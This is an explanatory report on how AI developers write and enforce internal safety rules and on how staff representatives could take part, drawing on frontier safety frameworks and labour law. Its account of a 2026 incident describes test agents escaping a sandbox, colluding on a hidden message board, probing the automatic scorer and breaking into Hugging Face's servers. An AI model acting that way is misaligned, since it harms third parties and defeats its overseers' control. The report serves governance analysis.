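# Employee and safety-representative participation in AI developers' internal safety rules

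## What internal safety rules are and who can take part in making them

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their staff train, test and use a model in their own work long before customers see it, and a mistake at any of these stages can do damage outside the company. Developers therefore have internal safety rules, written or customary, on how people in the company must act when their work could cause serious harm. Factories, mines and power stations have had such rules for generations, and in many countries the law gives workers or their representatives some part in them. At AI developers, executives and the safety staff who report to them have so far done most of the writing and enforcing.

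Internal safety rules can set conditions for a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries tasks and earns a reward for success). Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself over a long period.

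Internal safety rules can also cover internet access for an agent under test. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes a new rule that gives the riskiest research jobs access to at most a store of cached pages and allows other jobs to fetch live pages only on a case-by-case basis.

Internal safety rules can also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Such a rule sets out who must report a near miss, to whom and how quickly, and what the recipient must then do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a related rule at OpenAI, under which employees may flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements over disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders.

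Internal safety rules also include customary ones. If on-call engineers usually let an expensive test finish before they investigate an alert, that habit is the rule, regardless of what is written in the handbook.

All of these bind staff. Developers also train models to follow rules about what they may answer, which requests they should refuse and when they should give up on a task. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same event. After the incident described below, OpenAI promised to train its agents to stop safely when a task turns out to be impossible, and to decide who on its staff can stop a run. Only the second promise concerns an internal safety rule.

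Why not concentrate on the model, then, and leave the staff rules to look after themselves? Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, answer from the study of past disasters. Accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, and very often somebody in the organisation knew of the hazard. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal could fail in the cold. (Kroll and colleagues have no patience with talk of existential risk from future AI, which puts them at odds with many people who write safety policies at AI developers. Their point about organisations doesn't depend on that quarrel.)

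How serious the harm must be is less settled. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. These frameworks tend to set a high threshold for harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives OpenAI's threshold for "systemic risk" as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Internal rules have to cover much less serious events, because people who work on a run see odd behaviour and small breaches and have to act on them.

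### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

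METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable tasks, and the attack seems to have grown out of their attempts to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

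Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The weeks before the attack matter more for internal rules than the attack itself. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down the internal service they had been misusing. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level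 control of the service, and they repaired and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know of the message board or did not see what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and another had dealt with it in June.

A different decision on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began on or after 7 July, on a rebuilt service. But the model that did most of the damage had been in training during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. If a warning in late May had reached somebody with the power to stop that training, it could plausibly have changed more than ending one test a month later. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered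 an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

Employees may have given an even earlier warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report on two employees who had emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to this account, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

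Outsiders have checked the account of what the agents did much more thoroughly than the account of what people at OpenAI did. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, although METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. Most public information about who knew what inside the company, and who made the decisions, comes from OpenAI and from employees who talked to the press. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

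### The five functions of a rule

Asking who makes safety rules means asking who writes them, monitors whether others follow them, stops work when something goes wrong, sanctions those who break them, and reviews them afterwards. Events at OpenAI between May and October 2026 include an example of each of these five tasks.

Writing safety rules includes making decisions that people would not usually call rules. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. An internal safety rule should settle whether a dangerous test may go ahead without that monitoring.

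Monitoring produced signals in May and again in June. The weak point was getting them to someone who could act on them.

On-call staff were responsible for stopping work. OpenAI has since given them a firmer rule, which requires them to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also promised to clarify who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, and it temporarily paused some of its training.

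The best-known case of sanctions concerns information rather than a dangerous experiment. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees from its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They call this a pretext and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. An outsider can't tell which account is true, which is one reason to care about who decides the case when management accuses someone of breaking a rule.

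Reviewing is what OpenAI did in August, when it examined its own conduct and drew up new procedures for escalating a warning.

The functions also depend on one another. Giving employees a say in stopping work is less effective without some say in sanctions. An engineer who has the right to halt a run may not use it if the manager whose deadline would slip also decides on promotions and dismissals.

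### The ladder of participation

For each function, staff can have more or less say. At the lowest level, management decides and informs them. In consultation, management must inform staff and hear their views before deciding, but it keeps the decision. In a joint decision, neither side can act alone. The strict legal form of this is co-determination, a right under which a rule cannot take effect without the worker side's agreement or an arbitrator's ruling. At the highest level, staff or their representatives decide, and management has to accept the result, at least until a review.

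| Function | Informed | Consulted | Joint decision | Worker decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Staff receive the rule on internet access for test agents | Staff see a draft and management must hear their objections | The rule waits until the worker side agrees or an arbitrator rules | The people who run the tests write the rule |
| Monitoring | Staff get a summary of alerts and breaches | Representatives advise on what to monitor | A committee from both sides inspects runs and records | Representatives inspect when they see fit |
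| Stopping work | Staff learn that a run has stopped, and why | The manager asks the people on the run before deciding | A restart needs a manager's and a representative's approval | Any engineer on the run may halt it, pending review |
| Sanctioning | Staff know which breaches can cost them their job | A representative speaks for the accused before management decides | A panel from both sides decides | A panel of colleagues decides |
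| Reviewing | Staff read the incident report | Staff give evidence and comment on the draft | Both sides must agree on the changes | Representatives investigate and their changes bind |

A company can be on a different rung in each row, and the top rung is not always the best one. The right rung depends largely on how much time there is to decide. Management can spend two months consulting on a rule about training runs, but not on how to respond to an alert at three in the morning. So it may make sense to let individual employees stop work even in a company where they have little say over anything else.

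The table does not show whether staff hold their rung by right. OpenAI's responders may now end an experiment when the system pages them. This is formally a worker decision, but management granted the power, can take it back, and holds the responders accountable for how they use it. The arrangement is therefore part of a management-led model, in which executives, or safety staff who answer to them, write the rules, monitor compliance and impose sanctions. In a participatory model, staff or their representatives have a guaranteed role in writing, monitoring or enforcing the rules, which executives cannot simply cancel.

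### Four roles that people confuse

A safety-team employee's job is to find and reduce the risks of the company's models. Balesni, Korbak and Wang had such jobs, and Balesni has written that he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Safety-team employees may know more about the hazards than anyone else at the company. However, management can remove them at will, and they speak only for themselves or their team because their colleagues did not elect them.

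A safety representative is a worker, chosen by colleagues or their union, who has defined rights to information, inspection and consultation on safety. Representatives also have an ordinary job, do not need to be experts, and are not part of the company's safety team.

Union officers represent members on all matters affecting their work, including pay, hours, discipline, and safety. An officer can bargain with the employer, which a safety representative cannot do in that role, but may have to weigh a safety demand against a pay claim.

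Without being appointed, anyone in the other three roles can become a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger, usually bypassing the people in charge. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were staff raising a concern with their bosses. They became whistleblowers in the everyday sense when they described those emails to a newspaper without authorisation. Whether they made a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation, depends on the applicable law and on whom they told.

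A developer can truthfully say that its safety staff helped write a rule, and readers may take this to mean that the workforce had a voice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process draws on plenty of expertise, but the staff elect none of the people involved.

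### How an AI developer differs from a factory

Most of the evidence on worker participation comes from workplaces where the workers themselves get hurt. A machinist who argues for a guard on the press is protecting her own hand. At an AI developer, the harm falls mostly on outsiders. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of a third service, none of whom had any say in how OpenAI ran the tests. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and a large enough disaster would harm staff too. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, counts the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Employees do not represent the people at risk as machinists do, though they may well see a danger first and care a great deal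 about it. Airlines and chemical plants, where an accident can also kill people who never worked there, are probably a closer comparison than machine shops.

Many employees of AI developers hold equity, so a delay that makes the company safer can also cost them money. Factory workers seldom face this conflict between safety and their own finances.

Few staff at AI developers belong to a union. In a unionised factory, the union can organise the choice of safety representatives, train them and back them when a manager objects. At most AI developers, staff who wanted representatives would first have to decide who can vote, then persuade the company to deal with whoever is elected.

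## How management writes and enforces the rules today

With few unions to deal with, management at the leading AI developers writes the safety rules itself, mainly in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) have each published one. All three frameworks require somebody with authority to judge whether the risk is acceptable when a model may be able to cause or assist a disaster. The companies differ in who makes that judgment and in how easily an employee could find out who it is.

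### One rule in three companies

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months under its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Each report sets out what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards the company has in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could take over most of the company's research, one of the dangers the policy covers. Internal specialists assess the model and draft a report, and colleagues comment on any weak methods or missing evidence. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for the model can go ahead. Afterwards, the decision, report and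 comments go to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

The board and the trust must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risks its competitors already create. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to a procedure for granting exceptions. Otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret and apply the policy.

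Anthropic can start using a risky model internally between two Risk Reports, so a report may come after the model is already in use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public. The next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also covers a review process that precedes internal deployment.

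Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) from which OpenAI derives its thresholds, but it only advises on the safeguards for a particular model. The chief executive or his delegate decides on those safeguards, under the oversight of the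 board's Safety and Security Committee. The April 2025 version of the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both OpenAI bodies still existed in autumn 2026, and the committee took on a new member in September.

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version, the company left approval of the response to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The company did not specify there which of them could stop a project. The list predates Google's reorganisation of its AI work in August 2026, so the councils may now divide the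 work differently.

### What staff can see and say

Anthropic shares a lot of information with its staff but gives them little power to make decisions. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Comments on a draft go with it to the chief executive, the board and the trust, so a manager can't remove an objection by rewriting the passage it addresses. This is close to consultation, but the policy doesn't specify whom the drafters must ask, and the people who comment speak only for themselves. The company also granted these rights voluntarily and can withdraw them.

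Anthropic has already withdrawn part of one promise. Until July 2026, it promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It then narrowed that group, explaining that some information may matter to the risk assessment but be too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic didn't need any employee's agreement to make the change.

Employees at other developers have a smaller formal role. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows employees to request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. xAI says it surveys its employees, but a survey doesn't oblige management to act on the answers.

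### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt established practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with the passages behind it, an explanation and a suggested improvement. Governance is one of the four subjects assessed. Its criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency, and one group covers risk culture and whether staff can speak up.

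Anthropic came first with 34% overall, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
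| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though developers do not need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or an auditor. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because governance can borrow from precedents in other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still under development. If so, most developers could commit to much better governance now but have not.

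Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive dedicated to risk, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Many frameworks also didn't make clear who made the final decision or had a veto, and used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development.

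These marks are for documents, however, so a company can lose marks for a safeguard it has but never wrote down, and earn them for a speak-up policy that managers ignore. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria for good risk management come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos co-wrote both papers. A developer who rejects those criteria will not give the percentages much weight.

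The zero scores are probably more informative than the ranking, because seeing that a framework has no risk officer takes less judgement than deciding whether a good one deserves 50% or 75%.

### Changing the rule and moving the people who check it

Anthropic's 34% applies to a version of its policy that the company replaced about two months later. The new version withdrew a promise made in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was not unusual, since METR counted eight developers out of twelve in December 2025, including Anthropic, whose policies contained conditions for halting development.

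Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The more ambitious safeguards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to a pause that employees had voted for. But Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, and a promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when stopping would put a developer at a disadvantage.

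Anthropic has kept some commitments to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument about risk, Anthropic will match their standard before going further. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and will have to use its judgement. In April 2026 it clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but in most circumstances nobody can hold management to a promise to do so.

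Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, includes the lost pledge in a list of complaints discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. That record is decent evidence about the people now in charge. Employees can infer much less from it about what the company will do under other leaders or more pressure, which a written commitment was supposed to cover.

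Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees who disliked the February version of the policy could argue against it or leave. Under co-determination, that version could not have taken effect until worker representatives agreed or an arbitrator ruled.

In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Google had already announced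 a change at the top of DeepMind on 5 August. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) names Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the division's chief technology officer, as its new senior vice president.

Darth Sahara reports that Google said it moved the team to bring its safety and responsibility teams together and strengthen their influence on models and products. According to DIGITIMES, some people inside the company feared the team would instead lose independence and become worse at identifying risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

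Either view could be right. A team at company level may influence more products than a team inside one laboratory, but it may also be too far from the researchers to notice a problem early. It now works alongside staff whose job is to maintain good relations with governments. The old arrangement also had a conflict of interest, because DeepMind builds the models that the team assesses. It would be useful to know whether the team can delay a model from its new position, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

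### The case for management control

Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 are a good argument for leaving the rules to management. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model, the first main stage of building it, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that develop and run models, to work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend), security and monitoring. It was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was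 also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted any of these measures.

Only people who control a company's resources can do things like reassign a hundred engineers to monitoring. A safety representative can only ask for such a change, though she may embarrass a company that refuses.

Management can also act quickly, because two people can decide without convening a committee. This helps most with large decisions that require many teams to change their plans at once. In an emergency, however, whoever is on call decides, as OpenAI's responders did when they let the test run continue in June. The need for speed is a reason to give someone clear authority, but that person doesn't have to be an executive.

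Confidentiality is a weaker argument for excluding employee representatives than it seems. Safety documents can contain details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and they are less likely to leak when fewer people see them. But Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If the company accepts that risk, including a few elected representatives under the same duty of secrecy would add little to it.

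Having one executive decide also makes it clear who is accountable, whereas the two sides of a joint committee can blame each other. This works only if the company states clearly who decides, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks do not. Someone must also have the power to hold the decision-maker to account. Inside a company, that person is usually the same executive, or else the board has that power.

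### Those who gain from a release also judge its safety

The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also answer for the revenue it earns. If the two OpenAI employees in the *New York Times* report described their emails correctly, this conflict has already affected a decision, since executives responded to a warning about monitoring with an argument about the release schedule. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, also became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He may have judged every model with complete integrity, but the problem with the arrangement is that outsiders have no good way to tell.

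Enforcement has the same weakness. In 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own compliance with the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. The same company thus broke the rule, assessed the damage and then relaxed the rule, though its decisions may have been right and few companies publish such lapses at all. Its current policy provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

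Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is evidence on the other side, because the company had just listed its shares on the stock market. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the *Financial Times*, the shares were up 8% at the time of the announcement. One day's trading proves very little, but investors did not obviously react badly to the delay. Even so, Amodei wants legislation and does not ask the public to rely on the good sense of chief executives. Mathur reports that under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside developers with access like an employee's, and regulators could block a release or even internal use.

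A larger role for staff would not entirely remove the conflict, because an elected representative who holds shares feels some of the same temptation as the chief executive. Unlike the chief executive, though, she is not responsible for the launch date.

Possibly in response, OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an influential researcher on keeping AI under human control, was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that he would sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter leads.

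In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and a 15% risk over the next three, that a rapid acceleration in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

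Christiano's views make him unlikely to approve a model just to meet a launch date. But he is one member of a committee that oversees decisions prepared by other people and depends heavily on what they tell it. Even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response missed the warnings of May and June, and a director would have been even less likely to catch them. The staff did not choose Christiano, so he has no particular duty to bring their concerns to the board. He writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

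## Elected safety representatives and joint safety committees

OpenAI's staff had no vote on Christiano's seat. British employees in unionised workplaces have had their own safety representatives since October 1978, when *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* (1977) came into force, and EU law requires something similar. These representatives rarely make the final decision, but they have legal rights to get information and to make a case to management before it decides. An AI developer could grant most of these rights voluntarily.

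### What a representative may do

Under the 1977 regulations, a recognised union (one that the employer accepts as bargaining for a group of workers) appoints representatives from among the employees. The union can hold an election or pick them itself. It gives the employer the names in writing, and the employer has no veto. Where practicable, a representative should have worked for the employer or in a similar job for two years.

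A safety representative at a chemical plant, for example, can investigate hazards and dangerous occurrences, take up a colleague's complaint, present her findings to the employer, and speak for her colleagues when a government inspector visits. If she gives reasonable written notice, she can inspect any part of the workplace every three months, or sooner if the work has changed substantially. After a serious accident, she can inspect as soon as it is safe. She can talk to colleagues in private during an inspection, although the employer may be present in the workplace.

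A safety representative at an AI developer would learn very little from walking round the office. To do the equivalent of inspecting machinery, she would read the alert log, check which tests the monitoring covers, and ask the on-call engineers what they did the night before.

She does all this on full pay. The employer must give her as much working time as the role needs, including time for reasonable training, and she can complain to an employment tribunal if it refuses.

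A safety representative can also inspect and copy documents that safety law obliges the employer to keep, except an identifiable person's health records. The employer must give her any other information it has that she needs for the role, with a few exceptions, including for national security and for information whose disclosure would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety.

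The employer must consult the safety representative "in good time" before introducing a measure that may substantially affect her colleagues' health and safety. This duty covers new technology and starts while the employer is still planning its introduction. The regulations set no number of days for "in good time". After consulting the representative, the employer may make any lawful decision.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a safety representative from dismissal and lesser retaliation for doing the job. The 1977 regulations also provide that her functions impose no duties on her. If she inspects a pump and misses a crack, she has not broken any duty as a representative, though she keeps the ordinary safety duties of every employee. Without this rule, sensible people would refuse the role, and an employer could blame an accident on the representative who had inspected the equipment.

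*Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (Directive 89/391; EUR-Lex, 1989) sets minimum rights for safety representatives in EU countries. Representatives can see the employer's risk assessments and accident reports, must be consulted in advance, and receive paid time off and free training. They can also appeal to the safety authority if they consider the employer's measures inadequate. Each country decides how workers choose their representatives.

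### Workplaces without a union

The 1977 regulations are of little use to staff at most AI developers because only a recognised union can appoint safety representatives under them. If the campaign for union recognition at Google DeepMind succeeds, the union could appoint representatives there. Other employees in Great Britain come under *The Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996* (1996), which let the employer choose between consulting employees directly and consulting their elected representatives.

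Elected representatives under the 1996 regulations get paid time off and training at the employer's expense, and candidates get paid time to campaign. The law protects them, and anyone who takes part in the election or the consultation, from dismissal. Elected representatives have weaker powers than union appointees. They can raise hazards with the employer and talk to inspectors, but they have no right to carry out inspections. *Consulting with representatives*, guidance from Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends including them in inspections as good practice.

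The employer can also stop consulting the representatives and return to consulting employees directly, just by telling everybody. A developer's London office could probably comply by sending all staff a draft and the relevant information, giving them enough time to reply and taking their replies seriously. This may produce good comments, but no single employee has the time, training and standing to follow them up.

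North Sea oil and gas platforms have a stronger arrangement that doesn't depend on a union. Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* (1989), the installation manager divides the workforce into at least two constituencies of three to forty people. Each constituency may elect one representative, by secret ballot if more than one candidate stands, and a new election follows after two years. A minister can annul an unfair ballot. Contractors also vote, which would matter at any developer where some of the people who run tests come from outside firms.

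The offshore oil industry's rules on safety cases are probably the most useful precedent for AI. An offshore representative receives a written summary of the installation's safety case, can see the whole document, and can have copies of any parts she needs. Management must also consult representatives while preparing the safety case. OpenAI now requires safety cases for some of its research, and nothing about a safety case prevents a company from involving elected staff in drafting it.

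Offshore representatives also have what Step Change in Safety's *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*, a summary from an offshore industry body, describes as a direct line to the regulator. If two or more of them believe there is an imminent risk of serious injury, the manager must send a written report to an inspector, and a representative can send one herself. (Power to halt the work is a separate matter.)

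### Joint committees

Under the 1977 regulations, if two safety representatives ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must establish one within three months and post a notice listing its members. The regulations do not specify how many seats each side gets.

The offshore regulations are more exact. The committee consists of the installation manager as chair, at most one other management appointee, all the safety representatives, and anyone the committee unanimously co-opts. It meets at least every three months. On a platform with 200 workers in constituencies of the maximum size, the committee would have five elected members and two from management.

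Elected members hold a majority on the committee, but its role is advisory. It reviews safety measures, considers the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, which the manager is free to reject. It also cannot meet without the manager, who chairs it and must be present for a quorum. The committee does allow elected members to raise concerns together, and the owner must keep its records onshore for about six years. An investigator could later find out that the committee had raised a problem and what management did about it. Breach of an employer's duties under these regulations is a criminal offence, which gives managers a further reason to take the procedure seriously.

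### Whose safety the law protects

The rights described so far mostly protect the workers themselves, whereas an engineer who worries that a test agent will escape is usually worried about harm to other people. The directive's stated aim is to improve "the safety and health of workers at work". The offshore regulations cover workers' health and safety while they are on an installation, working from it, or boarding or leaving it. The British duty to consult applies to measures that may affect the employees the representative represents.

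On an oil platform this limit makes little practical difference, because an explosion would kill the crew first. OpenAI's hacking tests put hardly anybody at OpenAI in physical danger, so even if they had taken place in London with a properly appointed safety representative on the team, the representative could not have insisted on being consulted about the agents' route to the internet.

Some provisions offer limited grounds for considering the safety of people other than employees. The directive, as published on EUR-Lex, mentions "other persons" when it requires employees to take care of people affected by their work, and when it lets a worker act against serious and imminent danger if a supervisor can't be reached. But these provisions cover individual conduct and don't widen the subjects on which the employer must consult. The 1977 regulations let a representative investigate "potential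 hazards" at the workplace without specifying who must be at risk. A representative could try to argue that this includes hazards to people other than employees, though the surrounding provisions are about employees.

Safety representatives have a stronger basis for involvement when the issue is fatigue. Night shifts and on-call rotas affect staff health, so a representative can ask to be consulted on them. An exhausted engineer is also more likely to dismiss an alert, so a right meant to protect workers' health would also give the public some protection.

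The same limit applies to documents. If an employer can say that a report on a model's hacking ability has nothing to do with health and safety at work, the British regulations do not require it to disclose the report. A developer or legislature that wanted representatives to deal with model risk would therefore have to state explicitly that their remit includes serious harm to outsiders.

### Consultation and co-determination in Germany

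Management can overrule every representative's objection after consultation, but under co-determination an objection can stop the decision from taking effect. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives co-determination rights over certain matters to works councils, which employees elect and which are legally separate from unions. Haufe's *Mitbestimmung des Betriebsrats*, a German legal guide, calls this "genuine" co-determination, since on other matters the employer can still make the final decision.

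The English translation of the Act on the Federal Ministry of Justice's website lists fourteen such matters in section 87. The first covers the rules of the establishment and employees' conduct. The sixth covers technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The seventh covers arrangements for preventing accidents and protecting health, within the framework of existing safety law.

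If the employer and works council cannot agree on one of these matters, either can take it to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair. If they can't, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter further and vote again with the chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side can challenge it in the labour court within two weeks on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. The employer pays the committee's costs.

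A resulting works agreement is binding, and the employer must display it where staff can read it. Either side can usually end an agreement with three months' notice, but on section 87 matters its rules continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. Anthropic narrowed its promise of unredacted risk reports on its own. If a German works agreement on a section 87 matter had contained that promise, Anthropic would have had to keep it until the works council or a conciliation committee accepted a change.

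The council has less power outside these matters. It may not call a strike or unilaterally interfere in management, and it cannot veto a product launch.

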